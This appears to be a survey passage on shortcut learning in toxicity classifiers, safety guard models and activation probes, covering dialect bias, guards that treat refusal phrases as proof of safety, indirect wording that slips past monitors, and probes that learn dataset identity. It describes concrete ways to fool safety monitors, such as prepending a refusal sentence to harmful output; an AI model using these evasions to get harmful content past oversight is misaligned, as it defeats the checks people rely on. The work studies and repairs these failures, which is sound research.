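Dialect is harder to isolate than a word because it involves vocabulary, spelling and grammar all at once. Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. The second sentence also contains a word that many people consider rude, so the classifier may have reacted to the profanity, the dialect or both. Finding texts in the dialect also requires a model, and Sap and colleagues used one trained on 60 million tweets with location and census data. Because that model makes errors, they also checked tweets by people who had reported their race. Those by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive.

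The labels may also be wrong. "I am a gay man" is clearly harmless, but annotators disagree about dialect, and their judgements depend on what they know about the author. Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone. They answered yes 42.5% of the time without further information, 33.1% when told the dialect, and 30.1% when told the author's likely race. Some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, if annotators mislabel harmless tweets in a dialect, collecting more tweets with the same kind of labels will reproduce the bias, and a classifier that learns it will score higher on held-out tweets labelled the same way.

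### Concept activation vectors

A template test needs a word to swap. Negative sentiment and veiled hostility have no fixed wording, so auditors can represent them with example texts instead. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, collected 100 texts for each concept and averaged the classifier's activations on a few of them, chosen at random:

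v = mean of r(x) over the chosen texts

Here r(x) is the vector from which the classifier computes its score for text x, and v is the concept activation vector. For an unrelated text, the classifier's sensitivity to the concept is the slope of its score h in the direction v:

S(x) = ∇h(r(x)) · v

If S(x) is positive, a small step toward the concept raises the abuse score. The TCAV score is the share of texts, here 2,000 random tweets, for which this happens. The researchers repeated the calculation for 1,000 random choices of examples and compared the results with those for a "concept" made of random tweets. Unlike a linear probe's accuracy, S(x) shows whether the output responds to the concept, at least for small steps.

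They applied the method to classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. One trained on Wikipedia comments had a TCAV score of 0.96 for explicit anti-Asian abuse. For two sets of implicit abuse, such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus", it scored 0.00 and 0.32, and neither score differed significantly from those for random texts. They then used the method to pick new training texts that the classifier did not treat as explicit abuse. Adding 3,000 of them raised its AUC on mostly implicit anti-Asian abuse from 0.64 to 0.81, while adding the whole set of 16,000 raised it only to 0.72.

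*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) tested a classifier trained on 1.8 million comments with an objective that already penalised bias against identity groups. For sentences of the form "They are X", the classifier's TCAV score for toxicity was 0.87 with very negative adjectives, 0.47 with negative ones and 0 with neutral and positive ones. This pattern is sensible, but it did not hold when the name of a group replaced "They". For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the classifier stayed sensitive even when the adjective was very positive, so "Black people are wonderful" would tend to raise a text's toxicity score. For disabled people, it was not sensitive even to very negative adjectives.

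Swapping names in a fixed sentence would show that some names raise the score. This test also showed that the names outweighed sentiment, which the classifier otherwise used correctly, and that one group's name kept the classifier from reacting when it should have. Some of this can be learned without access to the activations. When the researchers appended "They are X" sentences to random tweets, very negative adjectives raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, and positive ones did not raise it. A larger set of templates with group names could therefore have revealed much of this pattern.

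The TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the output, but not by how much. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) adds a measure of size, the sum of the positive slopes divided by the number of texts, which is useful only for comparing classifiers. The paper compares classifiers on sentences that describe a protected group in very negative terms. Two of the classifiers had the maximum TCAV score of 1, but their sizes differed. The size was 0.04 for the one trained on Jigsaw's data, about the same as for random texts, and 0.15 for the one trained on a collection called TweetEval, against 0.01 for random texts. The TweetEval classifier was also the worst at distinguishing hateful sentences from objections to them, such as "You have to stop calling X disgusting". Its accuracy on this task, averaged over all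 thresholds, was 50%, no better than chance.

### Erasing the property from the activations

Balancing the data means retraining the classifier. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) instead uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to edit the activations of an already trained classifier. INLP repeats the projection until no linear classifier can predict the unwanted property from the activations better than by guessing. Only the last layer is then retrained for the original task.

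Their test closest to toxicity used a classifier that predicted whether a tweet was happy or sad. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English and gave the sad tweets the opposite mix. The gap in the table is the difference between the two dialects in the share of tweets within a class that the classifier labels correctly.

| Share of happy tweets in the dialect | Accuracy before and after INLP | Gap before and after INLP |
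|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.19, 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.29, 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81, 0.66 | 0.38, 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.45, 0.15 |

At 50%, dialect doesn't predict sentiment, and the original classifier is 76% accurate. Its higher accuracy at 80% presumably comes from using dialect as a proxy. Removing only the dialect information should bring accuracy back to about 76%, but it fell to 67%, so INLP seems to have erased some information about sentiment too. INLP also left a third of the gap.

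INLP also left behind gender information that a nonlinear classifier could recover. After 35 rounds of INLP on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. On the professional biographies later used to test SHIFT, INLP roughly halved the gender gap for a classifier built on the language model BERT and lowered its accuracy at predicting professions from 80.9% to 75.2%.

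Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain why this damage is hard to avoid. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a probe for an unwanted property will also use features of the main task when the property and the task are correlated, even if the property's own features predict it perfectly. Removing the probe's direction then mixes the two kinds of feature. A classifier that had ignored gender can begin to use it, and enough rounds of removal can destroy all the features the classifier needs. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the word vectors less.

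### Current moderation systems

Deployed moderation systems still react to the names of groups. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. By swapping group names in neutral sentences and estimating how much each word contributed to the scores, they concluded that the services often rely on words such as "black". In one partly machine-generated dataset, Google's service labeled 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were. Jigsaw's Perspective flagged too little. Across the whole dataset, it flagged 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, in which the hate was mostly implicit.

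*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three recent guard models. It used published test sentences in English, Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi (in Latin script), Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. In each language, 138 to 145 sentences expressed hate without slurs or profanity. Another 882 to 973 were harmless but resembled hate, for example because they named a group or quoted an insult to object to it. In most languages, the guard models were tested on a random sample of about 418 of the harmless sentences.

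| System | English: harmless flagged, hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged, hate missed | Hindi: harmless flagged, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7%, 60.7% | 4.3%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8%, 42.1% | 43.9%, 51.7% | 57.7%, 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3%, 15.0% | 43.4%, 49.7% | 22.7%, 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2%, 8.6% | 28.7%, 63.4% | 19.9%, 77.1% |
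| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7%, 0.7% | 69.0%, 15.9% | 56.7%, 40.0% |

The keyword list caught implicit hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms. The toxicity classifier was only slightly better than chance at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones in every language, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. The guard models did better, with average AUCs in nine languages of 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for each of the two larger models. In Arabic and Hindi, the larger models reached only 0.59 and 0.54. Native speakers who labeled the same sentences had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the sentences were clear enough to judge.

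These error rates don't show how much the guard models rely on group names. The harmless sentences also include quoted insults and profanity, and Sabadin and colleagues did not match them one to one with the hateful ones. A template test that changed only the name would isolate its effect. The guard models were also designed for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so they might reasonably flag a quoted insult that a hate-speech moderator should allow. All three authors have ties to a company that sells an alternative approach to moderation, though they tested none of its products and released their code and the systems' outputs.

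## Guard models that take a refusal as a sign of safety

The safe response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, so a guard model can learn to recognise refusals instead of judging harm. This proxy fails when a response contains both refusal language and harmful content. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces the proxy from the training data to the guards' verdicts and then presents a repair.

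### The training data

They started with WildGuardMix, which was used to train a guard called WildGuard, and GR-Train, which was used to train GuardReasoner. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced this family of guards, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In both datasets, each response has one label for whether it refuses and another for whether it is harmful. The table gives counts for the responses to harmful prompts.

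| Labels | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Complies, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refuses, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A guard that labeled every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would correctly classify 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

The pattern follows from how developers make such data. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) gave several language models prompts with an added instruction to refuse or comply, then had GPT-4 label the responses. They labeled refusal and harm separately because a harm label alone can't show whether a model refused. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), a refusal and a helpful answer are both harmless. Even with separate labels, a guard can still use one to predict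 the other.

The zero in the table is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels describe whole responses. A response that apologised and then gave harmful instructions would probably count as compliance, so some harmful examples may contain refusal phrases. Feng and colleagues had to test the guards directly to find out whether they had learned to associate refusal phrases with safety.

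### The paired test

They took 282 harmful responses from WildGuard's test set and added a sentence to the start of each, leaving the rest unchanged. Three of the sentences were refusals of a kind common in the training data. Three others served as controls: an unrelated fact, a remark about safety, and an announcement that the requested information follows. A response counted as a failure if the guard had called the original harmful but called at least one of the three edited versions unharmful:

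failure rate = responses that flip for at least one sentence / all harmful responses

| Guard | Failures with refusals | Failures with controls |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 8.9% | 5.0% |
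| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4 billion | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had caught only 67.4% of the original responses, and inserting refusals made it miss more than half of those. The controls show that the refusals caused these misses, not inserted text in general. For the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models, though, the difference from the controls is only about two percentage points, or six responses. Those two models had failure rates of 12.2% and 4.1% on a second test set, but the paper gives no control results for that set.

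The two Nemotron guards were trained on AEGIS2.0 (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) or a dataset derived from it. AEGIS2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses to harmful prompts. Some are direct refusals, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences or redirect the conversation. Feng and colleagues suggest that this variety explains why the refusals barely affected the Nemotron guards.

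That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The guards also differ in their base models and in the rest of their training data, and nobody retrained WildGuard with more varied safe responses to see if its failure rate fell. Adding safe redirections keeps a guard from identifying most of the safe responses by looking for refusals, but it leaves refusals just as reliable a sign of safety as before. A more direct remedy would be to add harmful responses that contain refusal language.

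In each of the three families with two sizes, the smaller model failed more often, by an average of 6 to 7.5 percentage points across two datasets and three places in the response. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general-purpose language models as safety judges and found a less consistent effect of size. Each judge saw a response and an equally safe copy with an apology added, and had to say which was safer or declare a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points. The larger model was more biased toward apologies than the smaller one in some families and less biased in others. Apologies had much less effect in realistic comparisons between two models' responses, where adding one changed a model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. These judges were not trained as guards, so the association between apologies and safety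 isn't confined to the datasets that Feng and colleagues counted.

WildGuard seems to respond to the meaning of a refusal, not just to its individual words. Fragments of a refusal caused fewer failures than the complete sentence, and a fragment that expressed no refusal caused none. But a guard can stop classing a response as harmful without mistaking the whole response for a refusal. WildGuard also outputs a refusal label, and when an inserted sentence flipped its harm label, the refusal label also flipped in only 62% of cases. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was 19%. In the remaining cases, the guard still classed the response as compliance.

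### Complementary masks

To repair the guards, Feng and colleagues looked for the components responsible and removed them. They worked with attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons in the layers that process each token separately. Their method adapts one from Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, and gives each component i a gate mᵢ that is either 1 or 0. If cᵢ is what the component adds to a layer's output, the gated output is

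Σ mᵢcᵢ

The set of gates, M, defines two versions of the guard. The retained guard uses the components whose gates are 1. The complementary guard replaces each gate mᵢ with 1 − mᵢ, so it uses only the gated components that the retained guard lacks. Both versions share the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed.

Training chooses the gates by minimising

L = 10 × L_correct(M) + 1 × L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 × L_sparse

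The first two terms are cross-entropies, which are low when a model assigns high probability to the target output. L_correct is low when the retained guard reproduces the original guard's normal behaviour, including on 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant responses. L_shortcut is low when the complementary guard reproduces the original guard's mistakes on up to 300 harmful responses where a refusal had changed the verdict. L_sparse is the average share of heads and neurons assigned to the complementary guard, so minimising it keeps that set small.

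Gradient descent can't directly adjust a gate that is either 0 or 1, so each gate depends on an adjustable number t. The gate is open if σ(t) is above 0.5 and closed otherwise, but training computes the gradient as if the gate's value were σ(t). After training, the researchers permanently zeroed the components in the complementary guard, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. The repaired guard takes no more compute to run than the original.

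They repaired seven guard models, leaving out the two Nemotron models because those had shown little of the fault. The table gives the average failure rates before and after the repair. BeaverTails is a third dataset of prompts and responses labelled for safety.

| Test set | Refusal at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.4%, 3.4% | 7.7%, 2.3% | 12.2%, 2.8% |
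| AEGIS2.0 test set | 20.4%, 4.1% | 19.7%, 5.2% | 25.3%, 6.3% |
| BeaverTails | 17.0%, 4.0% | 16.8%, 4.2% | 18.3%, 4.3% |

The repair carried over to new refusal positions and datasets, even though the masks were trained only on WildGuardMix responses that start with a refusal. This suggests that the same components are partly responsible for the failures in all these cases.

### What the repair cost

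Feng and colleagues measure ordinary accuracy with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful responses that the guard catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On WildGuardTest, the average F1 score barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%, and on the other two datasets it rose. But while average recall on WildGuardTest rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, the published scores imply that precision fell for all seven guards, from about 80% to 74% on average. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, precision fell from 70% to 56%, and false alarms rose from 79 to 168 of the 1,406 harmless responses.

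The masks may therefore have made the guards quicker to call any response harmful, which would also lower the failure rate. The loss allows this because every mistake the complementary guard has to reproduce is an "unharmful" verdict, so components that favour that verdict for any reason could end up in that guard. A general shift probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because WildGuard's failure rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9% while its precision fell only from 87% to 81%. It would help to compare these results with those from removing the same number of random components, and from lowering the original guard's threshold until it matched the repaired guard's recall, but the paper reports neither comparison.

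Masking only one type of component worked less well for WildGuard. When only heads were masked, 16.0% of harmful responses still flipped. Masking only neurons brought the failure rate to zero, but recall fell to 30.1%. Only responses the guard had caught can flip, so a guard that never called anything harmful would also have a failure rate of zero.

The repaired guards could still recognise real refusals. Among the five that output a refusal label, the average share of real refusals identified fell from 98.9% to 96.9%. Before the repair, adding a refusal to harmful responses made these five guards relabel 25.3% of the responses as refusals. The repair reduced this to 7.7%. The proxy and the ability to recognise refusals therefore seem to depend on partly different components.

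The repair worked least well on the two GuardReasoner models. The smaller one's failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 21.7% to 11.7% and the larger one's from 16.0% to 8.5%, while the other five guards ended below 3%. Some of the remaining failures may come from general instability, since these two models also changed their verdicts on about 5% of responses when a control sentence was added. Repairing them was also harder because their masks had to reproduce the written reasoning as well as the verdict. The refusal may influence the verdict through many steps of that reasoning, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

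Feng and colleagues tested the repaired guards with the same three refusals they had used to build the masks. Before the repair, adding three more phrasings raised the smaller GuardReasoner's failure rate from 21.7% to 28.1%, so three phrasings understate the fault in at least one guard. It is unknown whether the masks work on other phrasings or against someone looking for new ones. The researchers also used a single random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the results vary between runs.

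### Keywords in the prompt

WildGuard's training data contains another proxy on the prompt side. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that its safe prompts tend to be questions and its harmful prompts tend to be commands. They ranked words by local mutual information, which is high for a word w that is both common and strongly associated with a label y:

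LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y given w) / p(y))

They then tested WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, on lists of words that had no meaning as a whole. Both guards called these lists harmful more often as the number of words associated with harmful prompts increased. Adding words associated with safe prompts to harmful prompts caused the guards to miss more of them. With the most words added, WildGuard missed 20 of 683 harmful prompts and NemoGuard missed 135, up from about 5 and 40, judging by their recall on the unedited prompts.

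Adding a long string of disconnected words to a prompt is a cruder test than adding a single sentence. Feng and colleagues point out that the added words may change the prompt's meaning or provide real evidence about its label. The test shows that the guards respond to vocabulary, but ordinary prompts rarely contain such strings.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to correct WildGuard without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its keywords, and subtracted part of the score for the shuffled version:

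corrected score = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

Here f(X) is the guard's original score, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of words in the prompt associated with one of the labels.

| Correction at full strength | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| For words associated with harmful prompts | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| For words associated with safe prompts | 95.0% | 65.1% |

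These are averages over six test sets. Each correction improved one measure and worsened the other, much as moving the threshold would. The best F1 score at any strength was 80.8%, compared with 79.6% for the original guard. The keywords had made WildGuard more accurate on some prompts and less accurate on others, and the correction removed both effects.

### How explicitly a request is worded

Word lists can't represent a property such as tone. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) studied how explicitly a request states its aim. The study used 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Two language models checked that the three versions asked for the same thing, and two human annotators confirmed this for at least 97 of 100 sampled requests.

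Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. Qwen3Guard then flagged 40% of the indirect versions, 89% of the direct ones and 99% of the blunt ones. Length can't explain this, because the direct versions were the shortest and the indirect ones the longest. The chat model Gemma 4 answered 340 of the indirect requests but only 12 of the blunt ones. So the guard was weakest on the requests that the chat model was most likely to answer, and probes on Gemma's activations had the same weakness.

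Karne tested whether indirect requests are less harmful, which would justify a milder verdict, by grading Gemma's answers against the original requests. Gemma refused 344 of the requests in their blunt form but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

To see how wording affects Qwen3Guard internally, Karne used half of the requests to compute an explicitness direction, which is the difference between the mean activations for the blunt and the indirect versions.

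Karne then added this direction to the guard's activations at eight layers while the guard read indirect requests that Gemma had answered, taken from the other half. A full step is the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions. The table shows how many of the requests the guard flagged.

| Direction added | No step | Half step | Full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 26% | 91% | 100% |
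| Explicitness, with the harm direction removed | 26% | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness, learned from harmless requests | 26% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 26% |

The third row is the most informative because Karne learned its direction from 450 harmless requests at the same three levels. That direction should represent explicitness without harm, yet a full step along it had nearly the same effect as one along the original direction. The second row is harder to interpret because Karne removed only one direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and other directions may also carry information about harm.

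Karne's steering experiment added a direction, whereas Feng and colleagues used their masks to remove one. Adding a direction shows that explicitness can change the guard's verdict, but a large artificial push doesn't show how much the guard relies on explicitness in normal text. The evidence for that reliance comes from the rewritten requests. Karne ran the steering experiment on only one guard and describes it as consistent with the other results, not as proof of them.

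### Retraining with both labels

Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard. Feng and colleagues had not tried retraining for refusals. Karne trained each version on 450 of the harmful requests, tested it on requests held out of training, and reset its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The last column shows results for harmless questions that contain an alarming word.

| Training data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless questions with an alarming word flagged |
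|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

When indirect wording appeared only in harmful requests, the guard learned to treat it as harmful. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels mostly corrected this. But the guard also became much more likely to flag harmless questions containing alarming words, because such words had appeared almost only in the harmful examples.

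Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal. False alarms on alarming words fell by only about a point, and average recall on 24 other test sets dropped from 55% to 44%, the original guard's level. Many of the OR-Bench prompts are worded indirectly, so the guard may have learned that indirect wording is safe. Karne had more success adding harmless requests that contained alarming words at all three levels and penalizing changes to the original guard's output on harmless text. This halved the false alarms to 4.8%, and the guard still caught 88% of the indirect harmful requests.

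The same approach might work for refusals if the training data included harmful responses that contain refusal language. Karne's results suggest checking what else those examples have in common, since any style that appears under only one label can become another proxy.

### Cues in agent-safety tests

Guards increasingly supervise AI agents, which act through tools such as email or a command line. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) audited tests for these guards by checking whether a simple cue predicts a test's labels, whether a guard's decisions correlate with the cue, and whether changing only the cue changes those decisions.

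A cue can pass the first level even if no guard relies on it. In a public sample from LinuxArena, a test with agents working on live software, the average length of an agent's commands separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.91, but the LinuxArena paper does not claim that any guard uses length.

The most detailed case uses AgentDojo-Traj, a set of 1,220 agent steps labelled safe or unsafe. A tag that marks text from outside sources appears in all 352 unsafe steps and in 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, blocked 74.5% of the safe steps with the tag but only 0.4% of those without it.

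Some of that gap may be justified, because steps with outside text can be riskier in other ways. For the third level, the researchers chose 64 steps and reworded the tag without changing the text inside it. Haiku can give different answers to the same input, so they ran each version three times. They also included a placebo that changed only the input's spacing.

Rewording the tag lowered the share of safe steps that Haiku blocked by 16.7 points, compared with 3.1 points for the placebo. Replacing the tools' names with meaningless codes raised that share by 22.9 points. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version. The effect of rewording was much smaller than the 74-point gap, but the two figures measure different things. The new tag still marked the text as external, more explicitly than before, so the edit tested Haiku's sensitivity to the tag's wording rather than its presence. No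 human judges checked that the edits preserved each step's meaning.

The effects did not carry over to other guards. GPT-5.6 Luna had blocked safe steps with the tag 10.5 points more often than those without it, but rewording the tag did not change its average blocking rate. TS-Guard, a guard built for agents, changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps.

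## Probes for harmful prompts that learn which dataset a prompt came from

A linear probe can serve as a safety classifier. Running a separate guard model on every prompt requires extra computation, whereas a probe reads activations that the chat model computes anyway. But developers usually take the harmful training prompts from some datasets and the harmless ones from others, so a probe can label the prompts correctly by learning to tell the datasets apart.

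Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the last layer's activations at the end of each prompt. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. On new datasets, the paper reports drops of 15 to 99 points, though its detailed results include smaller ones. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. One probe on Gemma-3-27B scored 99.4% on familiar datasets but identified none of the HarmBench requests as harmful.

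A probe's accuracy depends on its threshold for classifying a request as harmful. If the threshold is badly placed, the probe could miss every harmful request and still rank them all above the harmless ones. These drops in accuracy therefore don't show what the probes had learned, which Wang and colleagues investigated with further tests.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy, usually above 95%, on data similar to its training data. The datasets therefore differ enough in vocabulary for a probe to succeed without recognising harm, but this doesn't prove that the probes work that way. For three of the models, probes trained on activations from the first layer, where the model has done little processing, also reached 94% to 98% accuracy.

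In the more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, and the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them. Both versions were harmless, so the difference must come from the wording. Some of it may come from odd phrases like "make a bread", which rephrasing would also remove. It would help to know whether rephrasing the original harmful prompts gets them past the probes too.

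The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test made of safe questions that contain alarming words. Yet three of the chat models, when asked directly whether prompts were safe, answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. The probes had therefore failed to extract a distinction that the models could make on these public datasets.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts, about 47% of the total, included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or other material that an AI agent reads).

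The usual evaluation, cross-validation, splits all the prompts into five parts at random, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats for each dataset. Fomin merged two very similar datasets first, so this took 17 rounds.

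The main measure was AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The probe then ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%. The same change lowered AUC from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 on two smaller Qwen models.

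Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label prompts from these 11 correctly by detecting which dataset they came from. For example, every prompt in Mosscap is an attempt to extract a password and comes with the same system prompt, which gives the password as "LIGHTHOUSE". A probe could label the whole dataset correctly by detecting that system prompt rather than the attack.

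Six datasets have official test sets, so accuracy can be compared on each. The two columns use different samples of prompts from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Other prompts from it in training | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
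| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (attacks and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The drops for Jayavibhav and Qualifire show that the problem also affects datasets with more than one label. Cross-validation also does little to predict which datasets will have the problem. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

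The gap may have causes other than shortcuts. Leaving out Mosscap also removes the only password-extraction prompts from the training data, so the probe is tested on an unfamiliar attack as well as an unfamiliar dataset. The overall AUC also compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, which may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Computing AUC within each mixed dataset avoids this scale problem, and those AUCs ranged from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA, a set of prompts with injections in emails, code and tables. At least some of the failures therefore come from ranking prompts incorrectly within a dataset.

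The probe remained useful under the stricter test. When the probe and the guard model Llama Guard 3 were both set to flag 3% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 60% of the injections hidden in documents and emails, compared with 27% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 did better on direct harmful requests, catching 97% compared with the probe's 64%.

### Retention scores

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% using the last layer's activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. The activations clearly contain information about a prompt's source, but this doesn't establish that the safety probe uses it.

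Fomin therefore looked at how the safety probe's weights changed when each dataset was left out. This analysis used a probe on SAE features, which are easier to interpret than raw activations. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i, the retention score is the lowest ratio of the two:

rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Suppose there are three datasets, A, B and C, and two features with these weights:

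| | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 |
| Feature 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.80 |

Feature 1 gets most of its weight from dataset C, while feature 2 keeps at least 80% of its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By that rule, 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma. On Llama, the share would fall to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rise to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

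Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, so a simple check would have raised doubts about them. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones and would have looked like reasonable signs of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

A low retention score doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcuts, but a feature that really represented password extraction would also lose its weight without Mosscap, because it wouldn't help classify prompts from the other datasets. In Fomin's additional checks, the stable features separated malicious from harmless prompts better and were active more evenly across the malicious datasets. These checks don't settle the question, because a feature for one rare kind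 of attack would do badly on both measures.

### Removing the shortcuts

If these features caused the gap, removing them should narrow it. Fomin removed all 14 on Llama, and the average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav.

Fomin attributes this result to redundancy among the SAE's 131,072 features, many of which carry overlapping information. If two features are active on the same prompts, a classifier that loses one can get the same information from the other. SHIFT, by contrast, succeeded by removing 55 of the 67 features with sizeable effects on the profession classifier. Removing 14 of the 50 largest weights leaves many more features that can carry the same information.

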